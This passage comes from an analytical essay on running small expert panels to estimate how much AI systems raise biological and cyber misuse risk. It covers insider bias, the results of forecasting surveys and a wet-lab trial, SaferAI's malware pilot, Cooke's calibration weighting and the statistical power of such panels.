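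Most panels would probably do best to take facts but not estimates from current employees of frontier developers. SaferAI's pilot suggests that a security panel can find enough experts in both fields elsewhere. Outside evaluators and makers of biological tools can give estimates on everything except products they have a stake in, and everyone should declare grants and public positions. If these rules leave too few people who understand both fields, as they might in biology, it is better to accept estimates from a limited number of conflicted experts than to run a panel that lacks essential knowledge.

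### An example with and without insiders

In an invented example, eight experts estimate the chance that a criminal group with a certain AI system succeeds at one step of an attack. The five independent experts answer 30%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%. The three employed by AI developers answer 15%, 20% and 20%.

| Arrangement | Estimates used (%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15, 20, 20, 30, 30, 35, 40, 45 | 29.4% | 30% |
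| One insider, who said 20% | 20, 30, 30, 35, 40, 45 | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| Independent experts only | 30, 30, 35, 40, 45 | 36% | 35% |
| Independent experts, revised after hearing insiders' facts | 30, 30, 35, 35, 35 | 33% | 35% |

In the last row, the two highest estimates drop to 35% after an insider explains that the system often loses track of its work on long jobs. The insider's knowledge changes the result, but the insider gives no estimate.

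Including the insiders changes uplift proportionally more than it changes the estimate itself. If the baseline is 10%, uplift is 26 percentage points without them and 19.4 with them, about a quarter lower.

The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 56 ways to pick three people out of eight, so if employer had nothing to do with the answers, the three insiders would give the three lowest answers in only about one panel in 56. But a real difference can have several causes besides bias.

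The insiders may be right. They may have seen the system fail tests of this kind of work, in which case 20% is the better answer and leaving them out makes the panel less accurate. Nobody knows the true value, so the organiser can't tell from the gap between the groups which one is closer to it.

The insiders may also have answered a different question, since someone who works every day on a product with safeguards may forget that the question assumes the safeguards have failed. Or the gap may come from a difference in field. If the insiders are machine learning specialists and the other five test company networks for a living, the two groups differ in expertise as well as employer, as the toxicologists did.

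People who expect AI to do great harm may avoid working for AI developers or leave them, as Bengio has urged. If many leave, the average estimate of risk among those who stay could fall without anyone changing their mind.

The independent experts could be the biased ones. If several of them rely on grants from funders who worry about AI risk, their answers may be too high, and their mean of 36% would look neutral only because none of them works for a developer. For the same reason, close agreement between the two groups would not prove that either was unbiased.

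The organiser can test some of these explanations. If the insiders raise their estimates once a facilitator reminds them about the safeguards, they had probably misread the question. If they can describe a specific failure and the other experts find it convincing, at least part of the gap came from the insiders' knowledge. Calibration questions about recent test results, where the answers are known, would show whether one group regularly estimates too high or too low.

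A more direct test would be to give insiders two descriptions of an AI system with identical benchmark scores, one labelled with their own company's name and the other with a rival's. If they consistently gave lower estimates for their own company's system, the name would be affecting their judgment. Three people are far too few to establish this, but an organiser who runs several panels could combine the results.

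The organiser should write down their chosen rule before anyone gives an estimate. Once the answers are in, deciding whether to include the insiders means choosing between 29% and 36%, and the organiser may also prefer one of them. Publishing both figures shows readers how much that decision changes the result.

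## Whether their estimates differ from those of other experts

No published study appears to have tested whether experts in both fields give different estimates from experts in one, or more accurate ones. A direct test would record what each person knew about machine learning and about biology or offensive security, then give both groups the same background material and questions. Everyone would answer before any discussion, to keep the answers independent. Some of the questions would need answers that later became known, so that the test could show which group was more accurate as well as whether they differed.

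A comparison with single-field experts would have to include both AI experts and experts in biology or offensive security. A virologist who knows little about AI and an AI engineer who has never worked in a laboratory may err in opposite directions, and averaging their answers could hide both errors.

The closest studies mostly compare biologists or security specialists with superforecasters. They can't show whether experts who also know machine learning give different estimates, but they give some idea of what subject experts get wrong when AI is involved.

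### Biologists on the pace of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, so some probably knew a fair amount about AI.

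The institute asked the 46 experts about their expertise in biosecurity and laboratory biology. Of these, 27 reported both, about 11 only biosecurity, and about 8 only laboratory biology. The summary gives a single median for all 46 and does not report what they knew about machine learning.

The median expert in the survey estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain ability. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% for the scenario in which AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

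Most experts in the survey expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected AI to match a top team on the virology test after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already did so. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second ability, answering long-form questions about biological threats.

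The mistake was a general one in early 2025. The superforecasters were not biologists, and they also expected these abilities around 2030 or later. The biologists' error therefore doesn't show that they follow AI too little or that people who knew both fields would have done better, though they might have.

The error is also only about when the ability would arrive. Nobody has been able to check the 1.5% estimate, because it describes what would follow from that ability. An expert can be wrong about the date by five years and still be right about the consequences.

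### A trial in a real laboratory

A later study did check experts' views on practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

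The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

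Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

AI may still have helped. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the tasks were pooled in a statistical model, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

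Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median forecasts. The table also includes the success rates the trial's team assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The last column is the difference between the previous two, which is not quite the same as the median uplift that individuals expected.

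| Source of the figures | People | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 47 | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8.2% | 16.2% | 8 points |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Trial team's planning assumption | – | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points |
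| **Result** | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Every group overestimated both success rates, the virologists by the most. By a standard calculation from the trial's nine successes, the true rates were plausibly between about 2% and 15% without AI and between 1% and 13% with it. The superforecasters' estimate of 8.2% without AI is within the first range, and their estimate of 16.2% with AI is just above the second. The virologists' estimates of 30% and 40% are far above these ranges, so sampling error in the trial can't explain them.

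It is less certain whether virologists in general are worse at this than other people. Parry and colleagues compared the groups with t-tests, which give a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

| Comparison | Forecast | Medians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | With AI | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
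| Virologists against everyone else | Without AI | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
| Superforecasters against both expert groups | With AI | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |
| Superforecasters against both expert groups | Without AI | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. But a t-test compares means, and a few extreme answers can hide a real difference between typical members of two groups. That may be why the p-value was 0.727 even though the medians were 8.2% and 20%. When Parry and colleagues resampled the answers, superforecasters gave the lowest estimates, biosecurity experts the next lowest and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. So this order is probably right, though far from certain.

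They also scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers. The most accurate fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, a top 15 with no virologists would occur about 1.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the t-tests, although the one-fifth cut-off is arbitrary and nobody planned the comparison in advance.

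### Wrong about beginners or wrong about AI

The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected 30%, more than four times the true figure, and expected AI to add only 10 percentage points. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.33, close to the pooled model's estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks (range 0.69 to 2.35). The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

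The match between 1.33 and 1.32 is partly luck, given how wide the range is, but the way an organiser asks the question still matters. SaferAI gives its experts a baseline and asks only for the value with AI. Had the virologists been told that 6.6% of beginners succeed unaided, and kept to the same ratio, they would have said about 9% with AI. The superforecasters, keeping to theirs, would have said about 13%. The virologists might then have been the most accurate group instead of the least.

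Virologists may have expected too much of beginners because the beginners they know are students with a supervisor nearby. This is a guess, and the trial gives reason to be wary of simple accounts of what specialists overlook. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find cell culture hard, because people usually learn it by watching someone experienced, but more than half of the group without AI managed it. Success rates were low for DNA assembly and virus production.

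DNA assembly is the trial's best example of a task that required knowledge of both fields to forecast. The models could give participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For DNA assembly, participants needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend the right fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. To foresee this, a forecaster needed to know both that mid-2025 models were unreliable with sequences and that DNA assembly depended on sequence analysis.

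The people best placed to foresee this did not. Active Site specialises in evaluating AI in biology, and its team consulted experts and ran pilot tests before the trial. Yet its planning assumption of a 21.6-point increase was further from the result than the virologists' estimate of 10 points. The assumption was not an ordinary forecast, because researchers choose such figures partly to arrive at an affordable sample size. But it is the closest the study has to an estimate from people who know both fields, and it was no more accurate than the other estimates.

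Some biosecurity specialists expect the opposite problem, that technologists will exaggerate. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects interviews with biosecurity experts, one of whom complained of a long history of technologists making the misuse of biology sound easier than it is. The trial can't confirm this, because the institute did not survey AI specialists who lacked biology expertise. The biosecurity experts also disagreed with each other. One dismissed language models as no threat at all, while another thought they would lower knowledge barriers faster than expected. They gave these opinions about a year before publication, and the models have changed a great deal since.

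The two surveys found that subject experts underestimated AI's performance on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices. In a forecast of total risk, these errors would partly cancel. But SaferAI's questions tell the expert to assume that the AI system has a certain ability. This removes the error about when AI will reach that ability and leaves the error about practical help, so the answers could be systematically too high. One trial with models that are now well over a year old is weak evidence for lowering anyone's estimates, but it is a reason to show panel members the trial's results before they answer.

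The same surveys offer weak evidence that experts don't apply their own conditional estimates once the condition is met. In the first, the median expert thought the yearly risk of a major epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. After AI had done so, the institute asked the trial's 77 forecasters almost the same question about 2028, and their median was again 0.3%. The respondents and the wording were not identical, and the forecasters may have assumed that safeguards would limit the risk. Experts in the first survey thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders could bring the risk back to about 0.4% even if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Still, organisers who collect conditional estimates should ask the experts again once the condition is met.

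After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second survey. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The middle half of the answers were also much closer together than before, perhaps partly because the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts.

They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. No repeat appears to have been published. These figures may be too low, since respondents to the first survey underestimated how fast AI would improve.

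### Two groups in SaferAI's pilot

There is no comparable trial for offensive security. The best evidence is SaferAI's malware pilot, which chose all its participants for their knowledge of both AI and cybersecurity. Because it included no other experts for comparison, it can only show how much the participants' estimates differed from one another.

In the scenario, a cybercrime group sends carefully targeted emails to an S&P 500 company and then installs malware on its systems. Murray and colleagues chose five Cybench puzzles that ranged from easy to hard, dealt mainly with attack and had some relevance to malware. Before each estimate, the experts read a summary of the puzzle. The team had drafted the summaries with help from an AI model, and a creator of Cybench had checked them. The 25% baseline came from professional forecasters in a separate study.

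The organisers split the experts into two groups because people in groups of more than five tend to make poor use of everyone's opinion. They separated colleagues from the same organisation, put people from the public and private sectors in both groups, and gave both groups the same material.

The table shows each group's mean estimate before and after discussing each puzzle, calculated from the individual answers in the paper's appendix. Group A had four members for the first two puzzles and three after that, while Group B had three and then two.

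| Hardest puzzle the AI system can solve (fastest human time) | Group A, first | Group A, final | Group B, first | Group B, final | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 30.0% | 28.3% | 41.8% | 27.0% | 1.3 points |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 43.0% | 41.5% | 27.4% | 27.7% | 13.8 points |
| Unbreakable (2 hours 3 minutes) | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 points |
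| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours 4 minutes) | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% | 25.3 points |
| Frog WAF (5 hours 30 minutes) | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% | 33.7 points |

The final estimates differ by 16.6 percentage points on average, and the gap is widest for the most capable AI systems, which matter most to a risk model. Group A expected a system that could solve the hardest puzzle to add about 47 points to the 25% baseline, while group B expected it to add 13.

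Group A, which thought a capable AI system could make up for criminals' modest technical skills, mostly considered how impressive it was to solve the puzzle. Frog WAF requires the solver to get past a filter that blocks suspicious requests to a website. One member had seen quite good attackers go to great lengths to avoid such filters, and gave 75%. Another thought Frog WAF was harder than the previous puzzle, partly because it combined several environments and programming languages, and settled on 70%.

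Group B thought that real malware development is messier than any puzzle and that few criminals use language models well. Its members asked how closely the puzzle resembled a real attack. Writing about the last puzzle, one member said the discussion had persuaded them to give more weight to whether it represented a real network and less to its difficulty.

Group A's and group B's arguments each draw on both fields, since each depends on a view of criminals' skills and of how far an AI system's ability extends. One would expect this if all the experts knew both fields, and it means that choosing people with joint knowledge doesn't remove the disagreement that such knowledge is supposed to resolve.

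### How much the discussion contributed

Murray and colleagues think the groups' estimates diverged because each group settled on its own line of reasoning. The individual answers give this some support. On the fourth puzzle, group A's estimates began at 40%, 55% and 60% and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. Group B's began at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. Estimates within each group moved closer together, while the gap between the groups' average estimates widened from 18 to 25 points.

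Over all five puzzles, however, the effect of discussion looks small. The average gap was 12.9 points in the first estimates and 16.6 in the final ones. Most of that increase comes from one member of group B, who gave 75% for the easiest puzzle and cut it to 30% after discussion, perhaps because of a misreading. Without that first answer, the average gap before discussion was 16.2 points.

Only the first estimates for the first puzzle came before any discussion of the puzzles. By the second puzzle, each group had already talked for five minutes about what solving a puzzle implies. Its members may have carried that reasoning into their next "first" estimates, and comparing first and final answers would not reveal this.

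On that first puzzle, the four members of group A gave estimates between 27% and 35%. Leaving aside the 75%, the other two members of group B gave 25% and 25.5%. Group A may therefore have been slightly more inclined to high estimates from the start, but a gap of about five points on an easy puzzle is weak evidence of this, and it is far smaller than the 34-point gap at the end.

Chance could also have produced the split. Five people gave estimates for the hardest puzzle, and there are ten ways to divide five people into a group of three and a group of two. In two of those ten, everyone in one group would have given a higher estimate than everyone in the other. So even if the discussion had changed nobody's mind, there was a one in five chance of a split this clean.

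An organiser can't tell from these data whether the groups disagreed because of their members or their discussions. To find out, SaferAI would have needed to collect initial estimates for all five puzzles before anyone spoke. That would also have reduced the pressure some participants felt to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

SaferAI's later ransomware study used nine people chosen for cybersecurity alone, but comparing it with the pilot doesn't show whether two-field and one-field experts differ, because the two exercises asked different questions. The pilot asked about one step in an attack on a very large company, while the later study covered ten nodes for attacks on small and medium-sized ones. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, members of the later panel also varied widely in how confident they were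 about their own uncertainty. SaferAI could begin to test the difference by putting the pilot's five questions to a new panel of security specialists who had never worked on AI. Because experts disagreed so much within one kind of panel, the test would need far more than nine people.

### Worms and lone attackers

A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to another by itself. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in waves of 17 to 21 respondents between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked about worms that destroy or lock data, such as NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017.

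The hardest part of building such a worm is finding what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and works without anyone clicking on anything. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. Their median probability of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more during 2026 was about three times as high in that scenario.

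The median expert and the median superforecaster broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but the expert expected AI to reach this ability in 2031 and the superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts were made before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. The two do not think AI has met their standard yet, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote.

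The two-year gap fits the idea that security specialists are slow to see how quickly AI is improving. But with only about 20 people divided between two groups, the gap between medians could easily be due to chance. The comparison also sets specialists against generalists, so it doesn't separate security experts who know AI from those who don't.

The agreement on the size of the risk is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents had read an earlier version of the report before answering. Righetti had used a similar method for his model of epidemics caused by a lone attacker, and he acknowledges that giving people his reasoning risked anchoring them to it. His 11 reviewers' median estimate was that AI with certain abilities would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. His own estimate was an increase from 0.15% to 1.0%.

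That survey probably included at least one two-field expert in biology. The body of the report names the six subject experts and their employers, none of which is a frontier AI developer. One of them, Jon Laurent, has a doctorate in cell and molecular biology and builds AI systems for science at FutureHouse. The others include a biostatistician, a specialist in unconventional weapons and a biochemist who founded a security consultancy. Righetti published the answers anonymously, so readers can't tell whether Laurent's differed from the rest, and one person's answers would be weak evidence anyway.

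Respondents within each group disagreed a great deal. In several cases, one respondent's whole range for a quantity lay above another's. The ranges within the expert and superforecaster groups were much wider than the differences between the groups' medians, so most of the disagreement does not come from whether respondents are specialists.

### Insiders and outsiders

Employees of AI developers might judge AI better than other people because they see more of it, but the available comparisons cover AI progress in general, not AI misuse.

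In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

This is the best evidence that knowledge of AI improves estimates of what AI systems will be able to do. But the company leaders may have been closer for reasons other than inside information. People who expect fast progress are more likely to start or join an AI company, and leaders also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic. AI improved faster than almost anyone expected during this period, so habitual optimists would have scored well regardless of what they knew.

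Anthropic's survey *The AI expectations gap* (2026) is less useful because it compares the company's staff with American adults, while a panel's organiser has to choose between that staff and outside experts. The staff expected more of AI by 2030 than the public did, but nobody can score those answers yet.

Superforecasters did badly in Todd's comparison but were the best of the three groups at predicting the laboratory trial's results. A tendency to expect little change would explain both results, since AI advanced quickly on tests but helped the trial's novices little. It would not explain why superforecasters expected elite exploits two years earlier than the security experts did, but that comparison is the weakest of the three.

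If caution explains the superforecasters' success in the trial, that success may not last. A repeat with current models could find a large uplift, which would make the lowest estimates from 2025 the least accurate. Experts in both fields ought to be able to tell when good test scores will start to make a difference in a lab or inside a company's network, but nobody has yet surveyed enough of them to find out whether they can.

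## Running and checking a small panel

Until someone runs a larger survey, an organiser has to get usable estimates from five to ten people with limited time. The answers can change depending on how the organiser chooses the questions and when members start to discuss them.

### Choosing the nodes

The sorting test leaves six nodes of the ransomware model that need knowledge of both AI and another field, and some affect the total much more than others. Murray and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of the uncertainty in the total comes from each node. Because the model multiplies most of its nodes, an organiser can do a rough version by dividing the top of each node's baseline range by the bottom. The number of attempts per group ranges from 75 to 500, so it can change the total by a factor of 6.7. The chance of running malicious code can change it by a factor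 of 4.5. The chance of spreading through the network can change it by a factor of only 1.6, so an organiser who has to drop one of the six nodes should drop that one.

These ranges describe uncertainty about the baseline, and experts' disagreements about uplift may fall on different nodes. After the first round, the organiser can divide the panel's highest estimate for each node by its lowest, then spend the discussion on the nodes with the largest ratios.

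SaferAI skips any probability with a baseline of 85% or more. Skipping one makes little difference, since a rise from 85% to 100% would multiply the total by only 1.18. But three skipped probabilities at 85% could together multiply the total by 1.63, so an organiser who skips several should report how much they could add.

### The order of work

1. Write down the rules for including insiders, combining answers and reporting results.
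2. Try out the questions on a few people who won't be on the panel.
3. Record which nodes each member is fluent for, who employs and funds them, and which unpublished results they have seen.
4. Ask calibration questions and tell members how they did.
5. Collect private estimates for every node before anyone discusses any of them.
6. Discuss the nodes where disagreement changes the total most, then collect a second set of private estimates.
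7. Publish the results for the whole panel and for each subgroup.

The trial run in step 2 can catch serious mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, reran SaferAI's ransomware study with simulated experts and found an ambiguity in the question about ransom size. The question sheet listed a 30% chance that the victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question asked for the average over all successful attacks, which is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. SaferAI's nine human experts started from $550,000, while most of the simulated ones started from $165,000. The two readings differ by a factor of 3.3, which is more than most experts would expect AI to change the ransom.

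For step 3, an organiser can borrow from the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a method in which experts compare their estimates and then agree on a shared one. Members begin by telling each other about their expertise, their vested interests and the evidence they are relying on. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020), this alerts the facilitator to possible biases and gaps in the group's knowledge. Members of an AI panel should also disclose any access to unpublished results, partly because a calibration question can't test someone who has already seen the result.

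Specialists may have little practice in putting probabilities on their opinions. SaferAI gave its experts simple exercises and advice on forecasting, and had superforecasters run the discussion and question people's reasons. It also tested whether one of its reviewers was paying attention. Before sending him 12 baseline probabilities to check, the team falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. An organiser who copies this test should also count how many genuine figures the reviewer rejects, because someone who objects to everything would pass.

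SaferAI's pilot lacked step 5, so nobody can tell how far its two groups differed before they talked. The size of the panel limits step 7. If each published subgroup needs at least three people to protect their anonymity, a panel of eight can report results by fluency or by employer, but not by both, because that would leave about two people in each group.

### Scoring experts with Cooke's classical model

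Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, is the best-known way to turn experts' answers to calibration questions into weights. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

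The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. With N questions, the organiser takes the share s of true values in each bin and the expected share p, and calculates

T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p).

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. The organiser reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores range from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

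An expert could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the information score is the sum over the bins of p × ln(p/r), where r is the share of the plausible range that the bin covers. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the average information score.

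In the invented example below, three experts answer ten questions whose answers are percentages. To keep the arithmetic short, the information scores use the typical answer's spacing for every answer and a plausible range of 0 to 100%.

| Expert | Typical answer (5%, 50%, 95% values) | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 40, 70 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 39% |
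| B | 25, 40, 55 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 60% |
| C | 35, 40, 45 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 1% |

For expert B, T = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.3 ln 0.67 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.2 ln 4) = 3.56, which gives a calibration score of 0.31. Expert C's ranges missed the truth six times in ten instead of the expected one in ten, so C gets almost no weight despite being the most precise. If A, B and C then estimate a node at 40%, 50% and 70%, the weighted average of their best guesses is 46%, compared with 53% if all three count equally. The full method can also drop experts whose calibration score falls below a minimum, which it sets at the level that gives the combined forecast the best score.

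The weights depend heavily on luck. B's weight would have been 77% if one of the two true values above B's range had fallen just inside it, and 23% if a third had fallen above it. Williams and colleagues cite a recommendation to use more than ten questions, and an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two people's calibration would take 1,546 judgments, which is more than any panel member will make.

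The evidence that these weights beat equal ones is also weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts a comparison in which Cooke's weights did better in 44 of 45 cases, but that comparison judged the results by Cooke's own formula, on the same questions used to set the weights. Williams and colleagues describe two other comparisons. One found that Cooke's method gave narrower but less well calibrated distributions than equal weights, and the other found little difference. In their own study, for a clinical trial of a diagnostic test, the Sheffield method did better than both Cooke's method and equal weights.

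SaferAI gives its experts equal weight, which is the safer choice for a panel of five to ten. As a check, the organiser can publish a version with Cooke's weights beside the equal-weight result. The calibration questions also give the experts feedback, so someone who learns that six of their ten ranges missed the true answer can widen their ranges before the real questions.

### Where to find calibration questions

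Good calibration questions resemble the real ones and have answers that nobody on the panel can look up. Evaluation results that an AI developer or testing organisation has not yet published work well. For example, the panel could estimate how many times in ten a new model completed an attack on a test network, and the evaluator could release the result after they answer. Lorenz and Fritz tested their simulated experts in a similar way, by removing one AI system's score from a table of benchmark results and asking for an estimate based on the rest.

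A panel that combines two fields also needs questions about biology or security. Panelists could estimate, for example, what share of last quarter's intrusions at small firms the victims noticed before any data was encrypted, and a firm that helps companies recover from attacks could supply the answer. Predicting how many beginners will complete a laboratory task with help from a particular model draws on both fields. Scoring each kind of question separately would give a rough idea of where a person is weak, though three or four questions of each kind are too few to rank anyone.

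The questions should not all come from the same source. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the classical score treats each question as independent evidence, which makes experts look worse than they are when the answers share a cause. If a new model is unexpectedly strong, an expert asked about its results on ten security tests may be wrong in the same direction on all ten because of that one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

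A simple correction is to multiply T by the number of independent questions divided by the actual number. If the ten questions in the example were equivalent to only six independent ones, expert C's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.029 and C's weight from under 1% to about 7%. Drawing questions from several models, testing organisations and types of task reduces the problem.

Regular forecasting questions may help people who follow AI more than people who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated it. This was a single experiment on benchmark scores,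 so an organiser can't assume the same would happen with forecasts of what criminals will do.

### What the scores can't show about rare catastrophes

Good scores on ordinary results are weak evidence that someone can judge extreme ones. In ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert expects only one true value to fall outside their 5–95% ranges, and about a third of such experts would see none. Ten questions therefore barely test how well people judge 1-in-20 events, let alone 1-in-1,000 events.

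Waiting for real events doesn't help much either. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic at 0.1% and another at 1%. After a century without such an epidemic, the evidence would favour the first expert by only about 2.5 to 1 (0.999^100 ÷ 0.99^100). The risk would also have changed many times over that century.

The format of the questions adds to the difficulty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a best guess and a range capture rare, enormous losses poorly, and they suggest modelling such losses separately. An organiser could ask experts for the chance that a single attack causes more than, say, $1 billion in damage, and which events would have to coincide for that to happen.

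Some parts of a risk model are easier to check than others. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's estimates with the results of controlled trials before adding those results to it. Such a trial can show that a panel overestimated how many novices finish a laboratory task, but not whether any of them would go on to attack anyone.

### Why one panel can't settle whether two-field experts differ

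With so few people on the panel, most of the gap between experts in both fields and experts in only one could be chance, so an organiser who reports results by subgroup risks reading too much into it.

Researchers usually plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference the study can detect at these rates is about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% threshold, and 0.84, from the 80% power.

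| People in each group | Smallest gap the study would probably detect |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 8 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.5 |

The formula slightly flatters small groups, and an exact calculation for eight people in each gives about 1.5.

On the hardest puzzle in SaferAI's pilot, the five final estimates had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. If that spread is typical, two groups of eight would probably miss any gap smaller than about 26 points. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, about 9 points, would take 64 people in each group, and a gap that size would still matter a great deal to a risk model whose baseline is 25%. At the acceptance rates of SaferAI's two studies, recruiting that many people would take more than 400 invitations (64 ÷ 0.55 + 64 ÷ 0.21), but the list of two-field experts that SaferAI drew up for the pilot had 20 names.

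Asking each person more questions makes their average more precise but doesn't add people. The realistic way to reach 64 is for several organisers to use the same questions and the same record of fluency, then pool their results. Until then, a panel that finds no significant gap should not report that the groups agree.

### Separating fluency from employment

A larger sample would not help if the two-field experts all worked for AI developers and the one-field experts all worked elsewhere. Suppose that knowing both fields lowers a person's estimate by 5 percentage points, and that working for a developer lowers it by 10. The average estimates would then look like this:

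| | Works for an AI developer | Works elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Two-field expert | 25% | 35% |
| One-field expert | 30% | 40% |

A panel made up only of two-field insiders and one-field outsiders would produce the 25% and the 40%, but the organiser could not tell how much of the 15-point gap came from fluency and how much from working at a developer. Fluency might account for all of it or none of it, and adding more people of the same two types would not help. If the panel had only one two-field expert from outside the developers, separating the two effects would depend entirely on that person's answer.

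Academics, government testers and independent security researchers who know both fields would fill the top right cell. For the bottom left, the organiser needs people who work for a developer and know only one field, such as a virologist hired to write test questions who knows little about machine learning. The organiser can then compare cells in a row to find the effect of employment, and cells in a column to find the effect of fluency.

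An organiser who mainly wants to know about fluency can leave out insiders and compare the two cells on the right. SaferAI's pilot suggests that organisers can fill the upper one, at least in security. The one-field experts should then all come from the field that the two-field experts combine with machine learning. For example, it is fair to compare penetration testers who know AI with penetration testers who don't, but not with machine learning engineers who have no experience of offensive security.

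The comparison would still need to account for experience, which would confound it if the two-field experts were mostly in their twenties and the one-field experts were mostly twenty years older.

### How SaferAI's nine experts behaved

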